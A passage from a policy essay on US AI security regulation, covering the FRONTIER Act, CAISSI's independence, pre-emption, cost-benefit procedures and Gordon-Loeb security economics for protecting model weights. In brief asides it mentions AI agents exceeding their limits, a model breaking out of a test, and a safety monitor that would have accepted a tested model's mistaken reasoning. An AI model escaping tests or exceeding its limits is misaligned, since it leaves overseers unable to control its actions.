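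A provider would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill doesn't adjust the fine for company size, so it would be minor for a company with billions in revenue but ruinous for the claims firm. The Attorney General must first give the provider seven days to comply, which means withdrawing the model from the market and giving the NSA access to it. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model in an afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the seven-day period is of almost no use to it.

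Coverage is uncertain too. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. That makes more sense than counting computations, since a small model may be more dangerous than a huge one, but developers would have to guess whether their models were covered until the board had developed its tests. The duty to give access has no starting date of its own, so it would apply before the board had met. The access and registration provisions also don't define "provider". If the claims firm fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model and each retuned version counted as a new one, the 21-day wait would take up its whole three-week cycle. Warner surely doesn't intend this, and a sentence exempting routine fine-tuning would prevent it.

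NIST would keep a public registry of frontier models. If its director found that someone had released a model without giving the NSA access, NIST would have to notify the Attorney General. This duty would change how some companies deal with NIST. They talk to it fairly freely now because it can't punish them, and some would be more careful with an agency that reports violations.

The less-discussed parts of the bill may be more useful to ordinary developers. NIST and CISA would run a voluntary database of AI incidents. Within 180 days, NIST would have to begin updating the SSDF with guidance on using AI to write code and review its security. CISA, with NIST and the NSA, would bring companies together to agree on best practices for model training supply chains. For its list of attacks, the bill cites NIST's 2025 taxonomy "or successor publication", so the reference will stay current if NIST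 replaces the taxonomy. But the bill also directs the NSA to use resources provided under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in effect.

### Size tiers and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has worked on AI proposals with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, and the bill gives NIST no role. The burden on a developer would depend on its size. The amounts in the table are totals over 36 months.

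| Tier | Threshold | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None routinely |
| Large | The above, with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; register and pay a fee | Independent audit every year |
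| Very large | The above, with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Respond to a verifier's recommendations | Licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months |

Adding a spending test is a good idea because California's law, which applies its main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue, misses a well-funded start-up that has a dangerous model and hardly any customers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but never lower them. That reassures small companies, but it is a mistake if training methods keep improving, because developers could then build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

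An auditor reports whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own published framework, while a verifier judges whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. Vague promises are hard to break, which is a problem under California's law that an audit alone would not fix. The bill addresses it by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

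Secure development is a small part of the framework, which must cover nine subjects. One is cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Another is how the developer uses widely accepted national, international and industry practices. NIST's documents would be natural candidates for these practices, and the Under Secretary could write parts of them into the minimum requirements, but the bill does not oblige anyone to do so. The bill also does not mention training data separately.

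For verifiers, the bill includes much of what Desai found missing in the Accord. They would need a licence, proof of independence from the AI industry and an approved plan of their methods. The yearly auditors would only need to have "demonstrated competence" and be free of any financial interest in the client. Developers couldn't make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but they would still choose and pay the firms that examine them, both verifiers and auditors.

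Verifiers would also be largely immune from lawsuits. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be found liable. Without this protection, perhaps no firm would agree to be a verifier, since one missed danger could bankrupt a small firm. But the protection also removes one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful, leaving the threat of losing its licence as the main incentive.

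Obernolte's text takes some account of the shortage of assessors that hurt the Pentagon's certification. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the market annually. But that year would begin for every very large developer even if the verifier had room for only one. The queue should still be short, since presumably only a handful of companies are that large.

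The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. A final order would need written reasons, so the developer would at least know what it had to fix. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model on the same ground by other means. The June action against Anthropic might still have been possible, because Commerce could have relied on export control without claiming a risk of catastrophe.

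The claims firm would probably not be subject to these requirements because it has trained no frontier model from scratch. However, the bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning when it measures the computing power used to train a model. Read literally, this might put a small firm that tuned a very large open-weight model in the lowest tier. The Under Secretary could resolve the question with a short clarification.

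### CAISSI's capacity and independence

A voluntary system needs testers whom developers and the public both trust, but CAISSI struggled in 2026. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, left in July. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that by November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It did, however, help write the October guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits.

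The White House has meanwhile moved closer to running CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that this began in the spring, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the Associated Press's finding that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

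A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department and the need for the centre's leaders to be nearer to the decisions. This is plausible, because a test result that reaches the President's advisers three weeks after a model's release is of little use. The Science Committee's bill would itself let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

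The White House negotiates with AI companies, promotes their exports and has restricted at least one company's models. If it wanted a particular model released or held back, staff who answered to it might feel pressure to slant their findings. A change in reporting lines doesn't prove that anyone has done this, but informal reporting leaves little record of who asked for what. Outsiders also can't compare the centre's conclusions with its data, because it publishes no research.

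The harm could spread to NIST's standards. Companies accept NIST's documents in private contracts largely because they regard the agency as technical and neutral, and an insurer would be less willing to cite a document it thought the White House had edited. The Science Committee's bill would help a little by establishing the centre within NIST in law and requiring annual reports to Congress on its budget and goals. But it wouldn't protect the director from dismissal or require the centre to publish its evaluations, and it would let the Secretary study moving the centre out of NIST.

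### Industry, safety advocates and the states

Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding cite reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Such a body could match the salaries engineers earn elsewhere and revise a test in weeks, while Congress might need years. The companies can also point out that Anthropic found its 2026 incidents by searching its own test records, which a company has a reason not to do if it expects a fine for everything it finds.

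That last argument is an objection to some kinds of law but not all. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report incidents confidentially, and the penalty would be for failing to report. The comparison with FINRA is also weaker than the industry would like, because the law requires most brokers to join FINRA and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would need an act of Congress to have the same force.

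Safety advocates argue that when a model breaks out of a test or a thief copies its weights, much of the damage falls on people who have no contract with the developer and never agreed to the risk. Customers won't punish a failure they never hear about, and one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. A careful company also loses time to a careless competitor unless both face the same rule. The Accord isn't binding, and some developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, didn't sign it. To advocates, the fact that six rivals were willing to promise audits suggests that they could accept a law requiring them. This is a good argument for compulsory audits, but it doesn't establish what the auditors should check.

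The sharpest dispute is over pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set terms for state purchases. Developers want a single rule because fifty different reporting forms would cost a great deal and protect nobody. That cost is mostly a forecast so far, since California and New York impose nearly the same duties on model weights.

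Opponents can object that the pre-emption clause would take effect immediately, while large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor. California might have to stop enforcing its law long before anything equivalent replaced it. If the Under Secretary issued the rules late, or wrote weak ones, no state could fill the gap. A court might also have to decide whether a California law already in force counts as "new".

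On substance, supporters can point out that the federal penalties, at up to $1 million per violation per day, are heavier than California's, and that state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal duties themselves. Their answer on timing is weaker, but Congress could easily fix the problem by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal one takes effect.

The clause may matter less for the security of weights than either side assumes. It covers what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. A state law that only required reasonable protection against theft, as New York's legislature first proposed, seems to fall outside it.

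## How regulators weigh security against compliance cost

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or a similar law, the officials writing the detailed rules would have to estimate the costs and benefits. NIST can publish voluntary guidance without most of this analysis, which helps explain why its AI profile contains no cost figures. The government often estimates costs only when guidance becomes binding, after most of the text is settled.

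### Four federal procedures

| Procedure | What officials work out | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (1993) and OMB's Circular A-4 | Costs and benefits of a rule and its alternatives | A "significant" rule, for example one with an annual effect of $100 million or more |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | Time and money people spend on supplying information or keeping required records | An agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies |
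| Regulatory Flexibility Act | Effects on small firms, and cheaper options for them | A rule that the agency must first publish for comment |
| Executive Order 14192 (2025) | New costs, and ten old rules to repeal for each new one | A final, significant rule or guidance document that costs anything |

Circular A-4 is OMB's manual for cost-benefit analysis. An agency describes what would happen without the rule, compares several ways of dealing with the problem, and estimates costs and benefits in dollars where it can. OMB rewrote the manual in 2023 but withdrew the new edition in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 edition, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. One difference is the discount rate, which officials use to reduce the value of later costs and benefits. The 2023 edition mostly used 2%, while the 2003 edition uses 3% and 7%. A $20 billion loss ten years from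 now counts as about $16 billion today at 2%, but only about $10 billion at 7%. The change makes it harder to justify spending to prevent harm that takes years to appear.

Estimates made under the Paperwork Reduction Act are precise but narrow. PRIA, an automated service that summarises federal notices, gives CISA's estimate for a new form on cyber incidents: 26,000 respondents, 198,250 hours and about $8.9 million a year. That is less than eight hours and about $340 per respondent. The estimate covers the time to describe an incident, but not the cost of preventing one or cleaning up afterwards. The estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes for the federal software attestation was similarly narrow.

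Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency must analyse a proposed rule's effects on small firms unless it certifies that the rule won't significantly affect a substantial number of them. The agency must consider cheaper alternatives but doesn't have to choose one. The claims firm could at least dispute the published analysis.

The ten-for-one order of January 2025 usually does not apply to voluntary NIST guidelines. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), includes guidance documents in its definition of a regulation. But *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), issued by the acting head of OMB's regulatory review office, counts guidance only if it is significant, final and costly, and has gone through that office's review. If a NIST guideline did count, the Department of Commerce could offset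 it by repealing ten old rules from anywhere in the department, including rules unrelated to computers.

National security rules are exempt, but Clark's test for the exemption is strict. The agency must show in a cost-benefit analysis that national security is the rule's main direct benefit. For a binding rule, the review office must also agree that the agency has good cause to skip the usual notice and comment. A rule on protecting model weights that went through ordinary public comment would apparently fail this test, however much it helped national security. The Pentagon's AI rules might qualify under a separate exemption for military functions.

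In fiscal year 2025, agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and only five significant regulatory ones, according to the government's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*. The 2026 plan targets 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026). An agency that wants developers to improve their security therefore has a good reason to publish guidance, which spares it from offsetting a new rule. Developers may still face much the same costs if their customers require them to follow the guidance.

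### When the counting starts

Companies could already report cyber incidents to CISA voluntarily when Congress passed a law in 2022 that made reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure. CISA then had to estimate the cost of its proposed rule. Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* gives the total as $2.6 billion over the period CISA analysed, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. Industry's share averages about $4,400 for each of the 316,244 organisations covered.

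CISA expected only 210,525 reports from all these organisations. Many would therefore never file one, but all would have to find out what the rule required. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) lists this "familiarization" cost in separate tables. Companies also spend time reading NIST's AI documents, but no one is required to add up that time.

The late start can also distort the estimate. Under Circular A-4, an agency compares the rule with the world without it. If most developers already follow a NIST practice because insurers insist on it, a rule requiring that practice will appear to cost them nothing. Clark tells agencies carrying out a new law to use a baseline from before the law, which captures the statute's costs but not those of older guidance. If one agency's text has no legal force until another adopts it, the adopting agency may have to account for the costs. Congress,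 state legislatures and private customers can make a NIST document binding without these procedures.

The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, wants Congress to require cost-benefit analysis for both new and existing cyber rules. In *When cyber rules can't prove they work, they become a security liability*, it argues that every hour spent matching controls to overlapping rules is an hour not spent on patching or responding to attacks. Its members would gain from fewer rules, but the argument is sound, particularly for a firm with one security engineer. The difficulty is in estimating the benefits. According to *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, a 2009 paper, security rules had largely escaped the usual analysis, partly because the probabilities and consequences of attacks were poorly understood. Requiring the analysis would not supply the missing data.

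### How much security a firm would choose

A regulator first needs some idea of what companies would spend without a rule. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a simple model of this in 2002, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, explain it for managers. Let v be the probability of a breach under current security, L the company's loss if it happens, and z the extra amount the company spends on security. S(z, v) is the probability that remains after the spending. The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

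net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar.

Suppose the claims firm has a 20% chance of a breach this year that would cost it $2 million, so its expected loss is $400,000. Suppose also that spending z on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to S = v / (1 + z/$100,000). These figures are invented, but the formula is of a kind that Gordon and Loeb used. The first $100,000 halves the probability to 10% and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. The next $100,000 lowers the probability only to 6.7% and cuts the expected loss by about $67,000, which is less than it costs. The best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

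The model's best-known result is that the best amount to spend on security is at most about 37% of the expected loss. This limit can be derived from Gordon and Loeb's other formula, which *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) gives as v^(az+1). Each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage, so the formula can also be written as S = v × e^(−cz), where c measures how effective the spending is. The net benefit is largest when cvL × e^(−cz) = 1, which gives z = ln(cvL)/c. Dividing by the expected loss vL gives ln(x)/x, where x = cvL. This fraction is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%.

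The limit is 37% of the expected loss, not of the data's value. For the claims firm, that is about $147,000, whereas 37% of the data's full $2 million value would be $740,000.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with later showing, independently, that the limit holds for any "log-convex" S. In a log-convex S, each additional dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

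Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that the limit can fail without that condition. It considers threats that a company can remove completely by spending some amount b, with S = v(1 − z/b)^k up to that point. If b equals the expected loss and k is just above 2, the company should spend almost half of its expected loss, or nearly $200,000 at the claims firm. With a small change to the end of the curve, this example meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Willemson saw no good reason for one of them, a smoothness condition that requires the curve's second derivative to be continuous. Without it, k can be close to 1, and the best amount to spend approaches 100% of the expected loss.

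Some safeguards for AI probably work more like Willemson's examples. If a developer cuts a training network off from the internet but forgets one connection, a skilled thief can use that connection, so closing it may improve security more than closing the previous ten did. A developer therefore shouldn't cite the 37% result as a reason to stop halfway through isolating a network.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also point out that the best amount to spend on security doesn't always rise with vulnerability. Their example assumes that spending reduces risk fastest on the most vulnerable systems. With $100 million at stake, the best amount is then $4 million for a system with a 60% chance of a breach, but only $3 million for one with an 80% chance. A regulator who requires the most spending wherever the risk is highest may waste some of that money.

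### Losses that fall on other people

So far the claims firm has counted only its own loss. Suppose a breach would also cost claimants and insurers $6 million that they couldn't recover from the firm. The total loss is then $8 million, and the same formula gives a best amount of $300,000.

| | The firm's own choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $100,000 | $300,000 |
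| Remaining chance of a breach | 10% | 5% |
| Expected loss to the firm | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss to others | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $900,000 | $700,000 |

The extra $200,000 prevents $400,000 of expected harm, but only $100,000 of that would have fallen on the firm, so a firm considering only its own finances would not spend it. A standard could therefore reasonably require $300,000, three times what the firm would choose to spend. That is 75% of the firm's own expected loss, well above the 37% limit, but only 19% of the expected loss to everyone.

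A standard can also be too strict. In this example, any requirement above $700,000 would leave people worse off overall than no requirement at all. So a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of the harm to outsiders and of how well the safeguards work. So far, nobody has good figures for either in AI.

Liability is another way to make the firm take account of outsiders. If claimants could recover their losses in court, the firm's own loss from a breach (L) would rise, and it would spend more on security without being told to. A safe harbour lowers L again, so the practices it requires need to make up for the weaker incentive. Security spending can also harm outsiders by diverting thieves to other companies. If that is its main effect, companies may spend too much in total, and a stricter standard would worsen the overspending.

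The original model also treats security spending as a one-time decision, although attacks often come in bursts. Callegaro and colleagues modeled each attack as raising the chance of another soon afterwards, and found that a company does much better if it can adjust its spending as attacks arrive. A standard that required firms to be able to increase monitoring quickly would therefore work better than one that fixed an annual security budget.

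### Break-even analysis for stolen weights

The theft of a frontier model's weights would be rare and perhaps extremely harmful, and there is no record from which to estimate its probability. Agencies often use break-even analysis in such cases. They calculate how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then judge whether it is likely to be that large. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a water rule that costs $105 million a year, which is worthwhile only if cleaner rivers are worth more than that.

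Suppose, with invented figures, that a security standard costs one frontier developer $200 million a year and a theft would cause $20 billion of harm to everyone combined. The standard breaks even if it reduces the yearly probability of theft by $200 million ÷ $20 billion, or one percentage point. If it would prevent half of all thefts, the yearly probability of theft without it must be at least 2% for the standard to break even.

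| Harm from a theft | Reduction needed in the yearly probability | Probability needed without the standard, if it prevents half of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10 percentage points | 20% |
| $20 billion | 1 percentage point | 2% |
| $200 billion | 0.1 percentage points | 0.2% |

Two officials can disagree about whether a standard is worth its cost because they estimate the probability of theft differently, and neither can prove the other wrong. Suppose both agree that the standard would cost $200 million a year and halve the probability of a theft that would cause $20 billion of harm. If one official thinks the probability without the standard is 4% a year, the standard prevents $400 million of expected harm a year, twice its cost. If the other thinks it is 0.4%, the standard prevents only $40 million, a fifth of its cost.

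Experience wouldn't settle this for a long time. If five developers each went ten years without a theft, those 50 years of experience would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any yearly probability of theft up to about 6% per developer. That range includes both officials' estimates. The calculation assumes that thefts are independent and always noticed, but a capable intelligence service would try to copy the weights unnoticed, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks.

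*Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* notes that OMB strongly recommends reporting break-even values. It also discusses a proposal to put limits on unknown benefits by comparing them with values that agencies already use, such as $9 million for a statistical life. This could help officials decide how bad a theft would be, but not how likely one is.

Break-even analysis is more useful for single safeguards than for a whole standard. If checking the hashes of model files costs $10,000 a year, it breaks even by reducing the yearly probability of a $20 billion theft or sabotage by one in two million, and hardly anyone would object to that. An isolated network that costs nearly all of the $200 million has to reduce the probability by almost one in a hundred, so debate should focus on the network.

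### One fee, two firms

Part of the cost of proving compliance is nearly the same for every company, which raises a different problem. Suppose an outside assessment costs $100,000, close to the Pentagon's estimate for a small contractor. The claims firm has 40 employees and, for this example, $6 million in revenue. A large competitor has a thousand times the employees and revenue. The last column accounts for assessors having more to examine at a large company.

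| | Claims firm | Large firm, same fee | Large firm, fee 20 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $100,000 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Fee per employee | $2,500 | $2.50 | $50 |
| Fee as a share of revenue | 1.7% | 0.002% | 0.03% |

Even if the large firm pays 20 times as much, the fee is 50 times larger as a share of revenue for the claims firm. If both sell the same service, the claims firm has to charge more or earn less, and some small firms will leave the market. The firms that stay may then face less competition.

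The fee may still be worth paying. Without a standard, the claims firm would spend $100,000 on security. With one, it would spend $300,000 plus the $100,000 fee. The extra $300,000 would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, a net gain to society of $100,000. A fee above $200,000 would result in a net loss. This assumes that the firm would ignore the standard if nobody checked. If it would comply anyway, the fee would prevent no additional harm.

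The firm might also cut safeguards to pay for the assessment. If it has only $300,000 to spend and the assessment costs $100,000, the chance of a breach rises from 5% to 6.7%, and the expected loss to everyone increases by about $133,000.

### Ways to reduce the burden

The most obvious remedy is to tier the requirements. CISA's proposed reporting rule uses the Small Business Administration's size limits to exempt many small businesses. But it covers some small companies because of what they do, as King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security proposes rule for reporting of cyber incidents* explains. This seems a good model for AI, because a size limit alone would miss small companies with dangerous models and give growing companies a reason to stay just below the limit. Tiering by harm avoids both problems, but someone has to judge the harm, which costs more than counting employees.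 Even a good exemption reduces security somewhat, because attackers can reach a large customer through a small exempt supplier.

A regulator can also accept evidence that a company has already prepared for someone else. CISA proposed an exception for organisations that already send very similar reports to another federal body on a similar schedule, according to Government Technology. If each of the claims firm's ten insurers sends a yearly questionnaire that takes three days to complete (an invented figure), a single report accepted by all ten would save up to 27 days a year.

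The amount of duplication across the government is harder to estimate. The Internet Security Alliance (2025) reported that its own AI-driven analysis had found duplication in 76% of cyber regulations, and that removing the redundancies would cut the number of core regulations by about 75%. These figures are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same set of rules. Of every 100 rules, 76 would contain some duplication, and removing 75 of them would leave one to cover everything the 76 had required. Rules can also overlap without being interchangeable. For example, a certificate for general IT security may cover the claims firm's office network but not its model weights, so if the regulator accepts it, nobody checks the security of the weights. If every customer accepts the same certificate, one assessor's mistake also misleads them all, where a second questionnaire might have caught it.

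Phasing in a rule gives companies time to prepare and assessors time to train. The Pentagon's certification and the EU's AI Act show that the schedule must fit the number of assessors or the progress of the standards. Delays can also grow. Congress gave CISA 18 months after proposing its rule to finish it, but by early 2026 the agency was four months late and planned more public meetings about scope and burden. The final rule was then expected in May, according to Mondaq's *CISA announces new CIRCIA town halls focused on scope and burden*. CISA may end up with a better rule, but the duty to report doesn't start until the rule takes effect. In the claims firm's example, leaving out the assessment fee, each year of delay saves $200,000 in security spending and allows $400,000 in additional expected harm. A regulator could limit this loss by requiring the quickest safeguards first.

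Shared tools reduce compliance costs without exempting anyone. CISA planned a web form for its incident reports, and NIST could publish test files, templates and scripts that any developer could use. One engineer at NIST might save a day's work at each of several thousand companies. There is little evidence on how much such tools save, because agencies usually publish an estimate of compliance hours beforehand and don't measure the actual hours afterwards. Shared tools also create a security risk, because a flaw in a widely used script would leave thousands of companies open to attack at once, and firms might stop looking for anything the script doesn't test.

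Automated compliance goes further because software collects the evidence and may also judge it. Machine-readable formats such as OSCAL already help with facts that a script can test. AI could extend this to written material, for example by comparing a security plan with a catalogue of controls or drafting answers to an insurer's questionnaire. In the Internet Security Alliance's analysis, AI compared the rules themselves, which is easier than checking whether a company follows them. It is hard to find good public evidence that AI reduces the total cost of meeting a security standard without missing more failures.

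A trial would need to measure both how much an AI checker reduces human review and how many serious gaps it misses. Suppose 1,000 suppliers submit evidence and 50 of them have a serious gap. If the checker finds 90% of the gaps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound suppliers, it would flag 45 suppliers correctly and about 48 wrongly, so people would have to review about 93 files instead of 1,000. But five suppliers with serious gaps would receive a clean result, and their customers might trust it more than they would have trusted a signature.

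The errors could be worse if suppliers and assessors use the same AI model. A supplier's model might describe a safeguard that exists only in the company's policy, and the assessor's model might accept the description for the same reasons the supplier's model wrote it. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with a monitor that would have accepted a tested model's mistaken reasoning. An assessor can reduce this risk by testing systems directly and having people examine a random sample of the suppliers that passed. The sample would also show how many failures the assessor's model misses, which a regulator would need to know before relying on that model.
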